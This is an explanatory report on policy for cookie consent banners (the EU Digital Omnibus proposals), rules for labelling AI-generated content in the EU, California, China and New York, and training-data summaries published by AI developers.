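Some self-reported evidence suggests that people do not answer cookie banners entirely by reflex. In a survey commissioned by the French data protection authority and cited by Google, 69% of users said they did not make the same privacy choices on every online service.

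Misleading design probably accounts for a large part of the problem. Where it hides the option to refuse, it raises the consent rate by perhaps 20 to 30 percentage points. Repetition makes people easier to mislead, and it would be a burden even if every banner were fair. An experiment could measure the effect of repetition alone by keeping a fair layout fixed and varying how many banners people had seen. It would be hard to run in Europe, where almost every adult has already seen a great many.

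### The Commission's proposal

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed reducing the number of banners as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes two new GDPR articles that would have done this.

Article 88a would have moved the rules on cookies that involve personal data from the ePrivacy Directive to the GDPR. It would have allowed cookies without consent for four purposes: transmitting a communication, providing a service the user requested, measuring a site's own audience in aggregate, and keeping a service or device secure. For any other purpose, sites would have had to let visitors refuse with a single click and, after a refusal, wait six months before asking again for the same purpose.

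Article 88b would have let people give or refuse consent through an automatic signal, for example from a browser. Websites other than media services would have had to obey the signal, and all but the smaller browser makers would have had to support it. According to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, websites would have had 24 months to comply and browser makers 48.

The two articles address different causes of repetition. Article 88a removes requests that hardly matter, so that the remaining ones mean more. The Commission estimated that half of private websites and 80% of public ones would no longer need a banner, though Bruegel notes that these figures include sites that do not need one today. Article 88b was meant for the sites that still track people. A person could decide once, at a convenient moment, and the browser would repeat the answer to each site.

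### Who objected

Google argued that a browser signal would sharply reduce consent. About 70% of European web users agree when a website asks them, but only 13% agree to the prompt that Apple requires iPhone apps to show before tracking them, and 25% agree to a differently worded prompt for Apple's own advertising. Google concluded that people say no when a request is not tied to a website they trust. It cited an estimate that consent would fall by 60% to 65%, which would reduce the 70% rate to between 25% and 28%, and that European businesses would lose €40 billion to €50 billion a year in advertising revenue.

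PPC Land points out that iPhone users have to answer Apple's tracking prompt separately in each app, whereas the browser signal is a central choice, which weakens the comparison between them. The 70% figure is also a biased measure of people's wishes, since most banners steer visitors towards acceptance. PPC Land also reports that a consultancy produced the revenue estimate on behalf of Google. noyb accuses Google of assuming a single switch for all advertising, although the Commission had said that people could still consent to particular websites and purposes.

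Estimates of what publishers would lose differ widely. Zimmeck's *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU?* states that targeted advertisements raise publishers' revenue by only about 4% over contextual or generic ones, far less than the 50% to 60% that Google cites. Zimmeck founded a rival signal, so both sides have an interest in the outcome. The figures may differ partly because they compare different things. Google's is for advertising space with no consent at all, where advertisers also lose the cookies they use to measure results and to limit how often one person sees the same advertisement.

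The exception for media services satisfied few people. Google said the exception would not protect publishers, because a personalised advertisement in a newspaper relies on data from other websites, which would have to obey the signal. Bruegel called the exception arbitrary, since other businesses also depend on advertising. Bruegel also worried that browser makers, many of which profit from personal data, could design confusing settings.

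The French advertising association Alliance Digitale wanted to delete both the browser signal and the six-month wait, according to PPC Land. It had reason to dislike the wait, because a site that can keep asking will eventually get many people to consent when they are in a hurry.

Privacy groups disliked most of the Omnibus but wanted to keep the signal. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus and ePrivacy* (2026) objected that splitting cookie rules between two laws would create overlapping regimes with unclear boundaries and badly designed exemptions. On 10 September 2026, a coalition of 19 groups, businesses and academics called for the return of Article 88b, which the Council had dropped from its draft. According to Rijo's *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (2026), the coalition described the article as the only simplification in the package that would benefit people.

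Germany and France opposed the signal because they feared it would harm European businesses, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. noyb names Poland as another opponent and suspects pressure from the advertising industry.

### Signals that already exist

Browser signals have a poor record where websites are free to ignore them. More than 15 years ago, some browsers introduced a setting called Do Not Track, and the advertising industry ignored it. Germany later created a legal framework for services that manage consent on a user's behalf, but did not require websites to follow those services' signals. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* that the German data protection commissioner had certified only one such service by June 2026.

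Global Privacy Control has done better because California, Colorado, Connecticut and several other American states require websites to respect it. The browser sends each website a short message refusing the sale or sharing of the user's data. Zimmeck puts its use at 385,000 websites or more and reports no disruption of online advertising in those states. From 2027, California will require browsers to offer the setting. But *Global Web, Local Privacy?* concludes that signals of this kind are not yet widely adopted, and notes that a website often passes a refusal to its advertising partners and relies on them to discard the data.

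Global Privacy Control would do less in Europe under present law. American state laws let companies track people until they object, so the signal only needs to express a refusal. European law requires consent, which the signal cannot convey. A study from May 2026, cited by Rijo, found that the signal could reduce European banners but not end them, because Article 5(3) applies to storage on a device whether or not anyone sells the data. Advanced Data Protection Control, an alternative from the Vienna University of Economics, lets users consent to particular companies and purposes. It would fit European law better, but websites have no duty to obey it.

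### What the Council changed

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed the browser signal from its draft in June 2026. The states could not agree on the rest of the draft that month, and in July they considered a longer list of exempt cookies instead (Tar, 2026, *EU member states asked about cookie exemptions ahead of digital rules talks*). They reached a common position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against.

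*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council struck out both of the Commission's articles and put its own cookie rules in the ePrivacy Directive. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists six exempt purposes. Four are close to the Commission's, and the Council added the other two, which are audience measurement for media services and the measurement of contextual advertisements. Contextual advertisements depend on the page, not the reader's history.

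| | Law in December 2026 | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes that need no consent | Only what is strictly necessary | Four | Six |
| Single-click refusal | Not stated in Article 5(3) | Required | Required |
| Wait before asking again after a refusal | No fixed period | Six months | Four months |
| Browser signal | Websites may ignore it | Binding, except on media services | None |
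| Start | In force | After 6 months for cookie rules, 24 for the signal | National laws within 24 months |

The exemption for contextual advertisements could let publishers measure these advertisements without consent. They would then lose less when a visitor refuses, and some may decide they can do without a banner. Sites that track people across the web would still have to ask, so visitors could learn something about a site from its banner, which they can't today.

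The wait between requests offers much less relief than a signal would. Suppose someone wants to refuse advertising cookies but has a 25% chance of accepting by accident or in a hurry each time a site asks. With a six-month wait, the site can ask twice in the first year, and the chance of at least one acceptance is 44%. A four-month wait allows three requests and raises the chance to 58%. Germany argued for three months, which would allow four requests and raise it to 68%. Under the Council's text, a person who regularly visits 50 such sites could still have to refuse 150 times a year. Rudl reports that the four months would also apply after a visitor consents, whereas Rijo and Cornelißen mention only refusals.

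None of this was law in December 2026. The European Parliament needs its own position before it can begin negotiating with the Council. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl expects a position in February 2027. Parliament could still bring back the browser signal, but it would have to persuade the governments that removed it. If the Council's version prevails, each country will have two years to change its own law, so some Europeans may not see fewer banners until 2029 or later.

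## Labels and notices that say AI was used

Several governments now require firms to say when they have used AI. The European Union and China require labels on some AI-generated material, California requires hidden marks in it, and New York requires a notice beside certain prices. Firms could put these notices on everything, as many have done with Proposition 65 warnings. But readers tend to trust work less when it carries an AI label, so publishers may also have a reason to leave out required labels.

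### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives different duties to providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. The maker of an image generator is a provider, and a newspaper that uses the generator to illustrate an article is a deployer.

Providers must mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it. This duty covers text, images, audio and video, including work that mixes human and AI material. The mark may be metadata (information attached to a file) or a watermark (a pattern hidden in the content). The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that providers must also make a detection tool available.

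Deployers must put a visible label on two kinds of material:

- Deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that someone could mistake for the real thing.
- AI-generated or altered text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as a summary of a town council's decision.

The text rule has a large exception. A deployer does not have to label text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. According to the guidelines, the reviewer must examine the substance and at least check the facts, so correcting the grammar or approving the text after a cursory look is not enough. If the publisher uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

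The rules also allow for minor AI help. Providers do not have to mark standard edits, which the guidelines say include correcting grammar, translating, making small colour adjustments and removing dust spots from a photograph. They must mark AI summaries and rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. Removing a passer-by from the background of a picture may be too minor to make it a deepfake, although heavier editing of a news photograph may count.

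A firm that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Article 50 sets no penalty for putting an AI label on human work, though such a label could breach general consumer law if it misled buyers.

Providers have less freedom to over-label than deployers do, because providers' detection tools must be reliable. The guidelines define a reliable tool as one that can distinguish AI-generated content from other content, so a tool that identified every photograph as AI-generated would fail.

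The visible-label rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Enforcement is only beginning. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Poland's AI office started work on 28 October, the first national enforcement body of its kind to do so, and the EU was still drafting common technical standards for marking.

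### A Code of Practice that dropped its grades

Firms can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, to show that they comply with the marking and labelling rules. The European Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Firms that do not sign must persuade regulators that their own methods are good enough. The Code therefore works much like a safe harbour, although signing it does not conclusively prove compliance.

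An early draft of the EU Code of Practice would have made AI labels more informative by requiring deployers to use two of them. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI Generated Content* describes one label for "fully AI-generated" material, with no human-authored element, and another for material that was AI-assisted or manipulated. The law firm summary *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (Freshfields, 2026) reports that the final Code removed this requirement.

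The Code still offers separate icons for AI-generated and AI-modified material, along with a basic icon with only the letters "AI". In user tests, people noticed and understood icons better when they included a word such as "modified". But deployers may use the basic icon, so a publisher can put the same label on an AI-generated photograph and on a real one with an altered face.

Hidden marks are harder to standardise for text than for images. According to Freshfields, the Code requires watermarks only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. Firms that sign the Code must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that people do not have to try each one in turn. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude models.

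### California, China and two American notices

California's AI Transparency Act, also known as SB 942, places its main duties on companies that make generative AI systems. In its original form, it required them to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to let users add a visible label. It did not require newspapers to label their articles. A company that failed to comply could owe $5,000 per violation.

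*California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that California state senator Josh Becker worked with EU lawmakers on the rules, which took effect in California and the EU at the start of August. Some companies seem to have been unprepared. In mid-August, *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that detection tools were missing.

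California soon changed the act. According to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 1000 took effect on 30 September. The bill removed the exemption for systems with a million or fewer monthly users, narrowed an exemption for media and entertainment, and rewrote the duties on detection tools.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, apply to AI services, users and platforms. AI services must put a hidden label in each file's metadata and a visible label on material that could confuse the public. Users must declare any AI-generated material they post, and platforms must check what users post. A platform labels an item as AI-generated if it finds the hidden label, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if it finds neither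 a hidden label nor a declaration but detects signs of AI.

These Chinese grades describe how strong the evidence of AI use is, whereas the EU's abandoned grades described how much of the work AI did. A photograph with one small AI edit could carry the strongest Chinese label, while a fully AI-generated image might carry the weakest if someone had removed its metadata.

The Chinese rules also come closest to punishing false labels. They forbid maliciously forging labels or harming others through improper labelling. A rival who falsely labelled a photographer's work as AI-generated could break this rule, but a publisher that labelled too many of its own articles as a precaution probably would not.

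Since November 2025, New York has required sellers that use a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. The required wording is the same regardless of how much or what kind of data the seller uses.

Maine's 2025 chatbot law is narrower. A business must tell customers that they are dealing with a machine only if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. The EU has a similar exception for chatbots that are obviously artificial.

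| Rule | Who must act | Penalty for a false label | Grades | Threshold for minor AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, hidden marks | Providers | Indirect: detection must be reliable | None required | Standard editing is exempt |
| EU, visible labels | Deployers | None in Article 50 | Optional | Minor image edits and human-reviewed text are exempt |
| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of generative AI | None for calling human work AI-generated | None | Exemption for assistive technology |
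| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users | Only for malicious or harmful labelling | Three, by strength of evidence | No general exemption |
| New York price notice | Sellers | None in the pricing act | None | None based on how much data affects the price |
| Maine chatbot notice | Businesses | None in the chatbot act | None | Notice only if customers might be misled |

### Do the four premises hold?

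The EU's visible labels meet most of the conditions for universal disclosure. Publishers can be penalised for omitting a required label but not for adding an unnecessary one. Labelling costs little because the EU provides the icon for free. Readers cannot tell whether a publisher used the basic icon after careful thought or just to be safe. The label's purpose is to distinguish AI-generated material from the rest.

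However, regulators do not accept every blanket statement. Under the Commission's guidelines, a disclosure is not clear if people can easily miss it, for example because it is in the terms of use. The duty also applies to each piece of content, so a label at the top of every article would be enough, but a line at the bottom of the website saying that "some articles may use AI" would not.

Chatbot notices are different because they can be useful even when every chatbot carries one. Like cigarette warnings, they help people compare the whole category with an alternative, in this case a human. They become useless only if businesses also put them on conversations with human staff.

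The premises leave out the loss of readers or sales that a label can cause, which in the four-option model helps determine whether a firm over-labels or stays silent. A hidden watermark does not put off readers, and shoppers cannot avoid a price notice by switching products if every product carries one. But a visible label on a news article or photograph can damage the work's reputation. Over-labelling should therefore be most common for notices that people barely notice or cannot avoid, and missing labels should be most common for creative and journalistic work.

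### A publisher with 1,000 articles

Suppose a news website publishes 1,000 articles a month on matters of public interest. People write 600 of them with no AI beyond a spelling checker. Another 300 contain passages that AI drafted and an editor checked. The remaining 100 are AI-written summaries that nobody reviews. EU law requires labels only on these summaries.

The publisher could label only the 100 unreviewed articles. This should not be difficult, because it just needs to know which articles an editor did not review. Freshfields notes that publishers who sign the Code must document how their review process works but do not have to record each review.

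The site could also put an AI label on all 1,000 articles. This would be lawful under Article 50, although 900 of the labels would be unnecessary. A reader who saw the label would know only that the article had a 10% chance of being an unreviewed AI summary, the same as any other article on the site.

A third possibility is to run every article through an AI tool so that the label is always true. If the tool rewrites an article before the editor reviews it, the exception still applies and the label is voluntary. But the publisher loses the exception and must label the article if the tool makes substantive changes after the editor signs off. A publisher could therefore create a legal duty to label all 1,000 articles, much as bakers did by adding sesame to their bread. Correcting a few commas would not create this duty, because that is standard editing.

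Under EU law, the publisher could also avoid labels altogether by having an editor review the 100 summaries. If a proper review costs €20 per article, this would cost €2,000 a month, which would be worthwhile if each label cost the publisher more than €20 in lost readers.

| Publisher's choice | EU | China, if it posts on a platform | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the articles and label what the law requires | Allowed: 100 labels | Allowed: up to 400 labels | No label required of the publisher |
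| Label every article | Allowed | Probably allowed if not malicious or harmful | Allowed |
| Rewrite every article with AI and label it | Allowed; labels compulsory if the rewriting follows sign-off | Allowed; labels compulsory | Allowed |
| Review every article and label none | Allowed | Not allowed for AI-generated articles | Allowed |

The EU rule's human-review exception makes blanket labels less attractive because the publisher can simply ask whether an editor checked each article. Without the exception, it would have to find out whether its writers had used AI anywhere in an article. Suppose this costs €2 per article, and 400 of the 1,000 articles published each month used AI. Sorting them would cost €2,000 a month, plus the revenue lost from readers put off by 400 labels. Labeling every article would avoid the sorting cost but lose revenue on all 1,000. The blanket label would be cheaper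 if each label reduced revenue by less than €3.33.

Because of the exception, readers can no longer distinguish the 300 AI-assisted articles from the 600 written by people. This may not matter to someone who wants to know whether the facts are reliable, since a person has checked them either way. But it does matter to someone who objects to AI for other reasons, such as its effect on writers' jobs.

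The publisher must also trust its editors to review the 300 AI-assisted articles properly. If they only skim them, the exception does not apply and all 300 need a label. A cautious lawyer might advise labelling them anyway. The 600 human-written articles would still be unlabelled, so the label would keep some of its value.

### Real photographs "Made with AI"

The best-documented case of over-labelling came from a platform's policy, not a law. In May 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on images on Facebook and Instagram when it detected industry-standard signals in the file or the user disclosed AI use. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, told TechCrunch that Instagram had labelled his photograph of a basketball game, and he suspected that a change in Adobe's cropping tool was the cause.

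Meta's label could mislead even when the signals behind it were accurate. If a photographer used an AI tool to remove a speck from the background, the editing software could record this in the metadata, and Meta's system then gave the photo the same label as an image made entirely by AI. This happened because the system applied the label automatically, with no threshold for small edits, and not because photographers over-warned out of fear of lawsuits.

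Meta changed the label to "AI info" in July 2024. In an update to its post *Our Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media*, it acknowledged that the earlier label had not always matched people's expectations. In September it moved the label into a menu for images that people had only edited with AI, but kept it visible on images that AI had generated. This reduced the false impression about edited photographs but also made serious AI edits harder to notice.

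The EU's exception for standard editing should prevent some of these mistakes, since providers need not mark the removal of dust spots or small colour corrections. But each provider decides whether an edit has changed a picture's meaning. A provider that fears a fine may mark every edit, and a platform that relies on those marks could repeat Meta's error.

New York's price notice may be a more recent example. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Uber was showing the notice to customers in the state, although the company said its dynamic prices depended only on geography and demand. Uber called the law poorly drafted and ambiguous. If Uber described its prices accurately, the notice makes ordinary surge pricing look the same as pricing based on a customer's shopping history.

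This may not be over-warning in the strict sense, because the law defines personal data broadly. It exempts ride services that use location only to calculate a fare from distance and time, but a firm that uses location in other ways may still need the notice. In that case, the rule itself makes the disclosure too broad. Either way, customers cannot tell from the sentence what data about them the algorithm uses.

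In *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, Irfan (2026) predicts that people will learn to ignore AI labels once the labels appear on a large share of everyday content. Evidence on repeated cookie banners and security warnings makes this plausible. But Irfan wrote before the EU's rules took effect and does not measure how often people now see AI labels. So far, people are more likely to see AI-generated material with no label than a human-made photograph falsely labeled as AI-generated.

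### Missing labels

Audits from 2025 found that platforms often failed to label AI-generated material. The publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms and found that only 30% received a correct label. In a smaller test, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight platforms, with metadata identifying it as artificial. Only YouTube told viewers, in the video's description, which Irfan points out many people never open.

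The makers of AI systems were not much more thorough about marking content. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% had visible deepfake labels. Platforms cannot pass on a mark that the generator never added, so these gaps affect everyone who later handles or sees the image.

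Newspapers seem to disclose even less. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,000 articles through an AI-text detector, which flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles and found that only five disclosed any use of AI. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the detector, and detectors make mistakes, but only a very high error rate could explain a gap this large.

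Scientific journals show what happens when nobody enforces a disclosure rule. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (He and Bu, 2025) found that most journals had adopted a policy on AI, usually one that requires disclosure. Yet in a sample of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, only 76, or about one in a thousand, disclosed AI use. The use of AI in scientific writing was growing quickly during that period.

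These audits show that very few publishers and platforms labelled everything when they faced little or no penalty for not disclosing AI use. The audits don't measure compliance with the EU's rules, because the researchers carried them out before August 2026. Even under those rules, many of the newspaper articles would not need a label if an editor had checked them.

A fine may not change this unless regulators can detect missing labels. Suppose the website with 1,000 articles a month belongs to a medium-sized firm with a turnover of €10 million. The largest possible fine is 3% of turnover, or €300,000. If the firm has a 1% chance each year of receiving that fine, not labelling has an expected cost of €3,000 a year. The firm publishes 1,200 unreviewed AI articles a year, so labelling them costs more than the expected fine if each label loses the firm more than €2.50.

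Customers can also penalise companies that don't disclose their use of AI. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, describes the backlash against the clothing retailer J.Crew after shoppers noticed that some of its product photographs were AI-generated and unlabelled. The firm suggests that many people minded the lack of disclosure more than the images. A well-known brand with attentive customers may therefore have a stronger reason to label than an obscure website, but only if people can still recognise AI images by eye.

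### How a label changes trust

Experiments give publishers some reason to avoid AI labels. Toff and Simon (2024), in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, showed news articles to 1,483 Americans and told some of them that the articles were AI-generated. Those who saw the label trusted the news organisation about half a point less on an 11-point scale, though they did not judge the articles less accurate or fair. Much of the loss of trust disappeared when the article also listed its sources.

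*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports a similar penalty in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI system had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label.

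The second experiment helps explain the result. People assumed that a labelled headline was entirely the work of AI, with no human supervision. When the researchers told them that AI had played a smaller part, the penalty largely disappeared. If a publisher labels an article because AI improved a few paragraphs, readers therefore penalize it as though AI had written the whole article.

Labels do not always change people's reactions. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference, although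 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it.

The studies may disagree because they measured different things. A reader can think less of a newspaper for using AI and still find an argument convincing. Describing the AI model as an expert may also have made it sound more reliable. For a publisher, the loss of trust is probably the result that matters, because its business depends on readers coming back.

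Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled material. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU, showing them true and false claims, each with either a human-made or an AI-generated image. People were less likely to believe a false claim when its AI-generated image had a label, as a regulator would want. But labels on AI-generated images also made people less likely to believe true claims.

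When some images had labels, people found false claims more credible if they came with an unlabelled human-made image. They seem to have treated the missing label as a sign that the claim was true. This is a mistake even if every label is correct, because a genuine photograph can accompany a false claim. The mistake is more dangerous when many AI-generated images have no label, as in Indicator's audit.

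Suppose 200 of 1,000 images are AI-generated, and platforms label 30% of those and nothing else. All 60 labels are correct, so a label is conclusive evidence that an image is AI-generated. But 140 of the 940 unlabelled images, or about 15%, are also AI-generated, compared with 20% of all images. A missing label is therefore only weak evidence that an image is real, and people may rely on it far too much.

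### What the label can mean when most work involves AI

It is hard to know how much published work now involves AI. Russell and colleagues' figure of 9% for American newspapers dates from 2025, and a detector may miss light editing. Lewis Silkin repeats a celebrity manager's claim that AI helps make 40% to 60% of the content from some big brands, but that is one person's impression. The share will presumably rise as more writing and editing software includes AI tools.

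A label that means "AI was used" will become less useful as AI use spreads, even if every firm applies it honestly. Suppose AI plays some part in 950 of 1,000 articles, and only 50 articles, all among those 950, are published without human review. If all 950 are labelled, a labelled article has a 5.3% chance of being unreviewed, compared with 5% for any article. The label's likelihood ratio for unreviewed work is about 1.06, so it barely helps readers identify that work.

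The same label would still give readers who want to avoid AI completely what they need, because the 50 unlabelled articles would be free of it. Readers who worry about invented facts or faked events need a narrower label, so whether a label is too broad depends on what the reader wants to know.

Graded labels could serve both groups, which is a good argument for the system that the EU's Code abandoned. A reader could ignore an "AI-assisted" label and pay attention to a "fully AI-generated" one. Grades would also correct the belief that a labelled article is entirely AI's work. But publishers would have to decide where assistance ends, and would have an incentive to add one human sentence to an AI-written article to avoid the "fully AI-generated" label.

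Most work might eventually be graded "assisted", just as most appliances came to be rated A for energy use. That would do little harm if the "fully generated" grade remained reliable, because readers could still find the few items they most want to identify.

The EU's rule requires a label on an article only if AI generated or altered the text and no person properly reviewed it. Readers who understood this could treat the label as a warning that nobody had checked the facts, and it would remain useful even if every journalist used AI. However, the icon shows only "AI", and a conscientious publisher may also put it on articles that an editor has checked. As more publishers do this, readers will be less able to tell from the label whether anyone checked an article.

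## Model cards, system cards and training-data summaries

A model card describes an AI model's uses, data, test results and limits, whereas an AI label shows that a firm used AI. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, asking developers to state in a page or two who had built a model, what it was for, which uses to avoid, what data had gone into training and testing it, and how well it worked for different groups of people. According to The AI Downside's explainer *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), the idea came from the labels on food and electronics.

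Large developers now publish much longer documents, usually called system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for example, reports more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside experts, an average of roughly 12 hours each. Developers usually disclose far less about their training data. California and the European Union now require them to publish summaries of it.

### Why the wording matters

The law requires a training-data summary for every model it covers, so readers learn nothing about a model from the fact that it has one. A sesame label, by contrast, is informative because bread without sesame doesn't need one. Any information in a summary has to come from its wording, and a developer can defeat the rule by writing sentences that would be true of any model.

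Readers have little chance of discovering what such sentences leave out, and mostly have to rely on the developer's account of what it used. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so questioning the model does not reveal everything in its training data. A model can also stitch fragments together into a passage that matches, word for word, a text that was not in the data.

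One way to detect generic text is to check whether a sentence would still be true on a rival's card with the company's name changed. "We train on publicly available data" would be true on almost any card, whereas few companies could truthfully write "We generated synthetic data with GPT-5.5."

Loose wording is one reason the same sentence can appear on many cards. "Our data may include copyrighted material" is true even of a developer that used only public-domain books. Suppose nine of ten developers used copyrighted works. If all ten write "may include", the likelihood ratio is 1, so the sentence doesn't help a reader tell which developers used them. A reader could identify the exception if nine wrote "includes" and one wrote "does not include".

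A regulator learns little from even a plainly worded disclosure when nearly every developer would give the same one. "Our data includes copyrighted material" is clear, but it would be true of most large models. To learn more, the regulator would have to ask a different question, such as which works a developer used or how many.

The test also has to concern the facts the law requires. In its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), Inflection AI says its datasets further its mission to create models that "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)". No rival would copy that sentence, but it repeats the company's marketing instead of describing its data.

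### California's "high-level summary"

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists 12 topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The law covers systems released as far back as January 2022 and has no exemption for small companies.

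The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law does not define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism. Popular AI reports that California could probably enforce the law through its general law on unfair competition, and that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so.

The bill was originally much stricter. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an early draft required developers to document each dataset separately, including its source or owner, its format and some sample values. Shen and colleagues report that a committee replaced "a description" with "a high-level summary" after opponents objected that the bill was technically difficult, poorly defined and a threat to trade secrets. They report that the Senate later let developers give the number of data points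 as a general range.

### What the developers posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. Anthropic's disclosure is longer. Johnston's critical commentary, *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, compares Anthropic's disclosure with the law's requirements.

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
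|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners' data, data from users and trainers, synthetic data: generic | The public internet, third parties, users who opted in, internal data: generic |
| Copyrighted material | Data "may be protected by copyright": generic | "May include" material that others have rights to: generic |
| Personal or consumer information | "May include" both: generic | "May include" consumer information if the sources contain it: generic |
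| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens": generic | "Billions of tokens": generic and probably much too low |
| Time of collection | From about 2018 to the present: specific | Varies by model, with a reference to each model's card: generic |
| First use of the data | 2021: specific | No date: missing |

Anthropic's answer about consumer information is true by definition, because data always includes whatever its sources contain. Its figure of "billions of tokens" is hard to believe. Johnston notes that Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion tokens.

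OpenAI's dates are the only specific answers in the table, but they are puzzling. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so it must have used training data before 2021. The date presumably refers only to systems that the law covers, but readers can learn little about any one model from a single date for all of them.

Other developers used similar wording. Shen and colleagues report that Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. In it, Google acknowledged that its datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material. A developer that used no copyrighted material could have written the same sentence, though Shen and colleagues treat it as a direct admission that Google might be training on such material. Inflection AI listed "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", and Popular AI reports that xAI, the developer of the Grok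 chatbot, also named broad categories of data.

The similarity doesn't prove that each company was trying to hide something, because a cautious lawyer has good reason to copy wording that others already use, as with the standard Proposition 65 warning. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that many developers seemed to be waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their texts, and would probably base their own on them. Another law firm's fill-in template is available through Mondaq.

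Johnston suspects that AI wrote Anthropic's text. The detector Pangram classified the text as entirely AI-generated, and its makers claim that it wrongly flags only one human document in 10,000. Johnston concludes that the classification has about a 99.99% chance of being right. That does not follow, because the claimed error rate is the share of human documents that Pangram flags, not the share of flagged documents that are human. The result is still strong evidence if the claimed rate is correct.

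It matters more whether anyone examined Anthropic's data before publishing the text. Johnston asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write a deliberately vague disclosure for an imaginary AI company that followed standard industry practice. Some of the phrases Claude wrote were nearly identical to Anthropic's. A sentence that a chatbot can write without seeing a company's records cannot reveal much about those records.

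Johnston suggests that legislators may have wanted developers to investigate their own data and perhaps change how they collect it. Generic text can also let developers avoid this, because they can write that their data "may include" personal information without checking.

Johnston finds both omissions and generic statements in Anthropic's disclosure. In 2024 the company hired someone to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, but the sources it discloses do not include scanned books. Johnston allows that Anthropic might count them as third-party data if a contractor did the scanning. A regulator could ask about the missing books directly, whereas a developer that has written "may include copyrighted material" can argue that it has already answered the question. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's disclosure may be the best among its peers.

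### The EU's form

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Developers have to follow the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which asks for several things by name:

- Large public datasets. The developer must name any dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. If it used 20 trillion tokens of public text, it would have to name every dataset larger than 600 billion tokens.
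- Crawlers. These are the programs that collect web pages.
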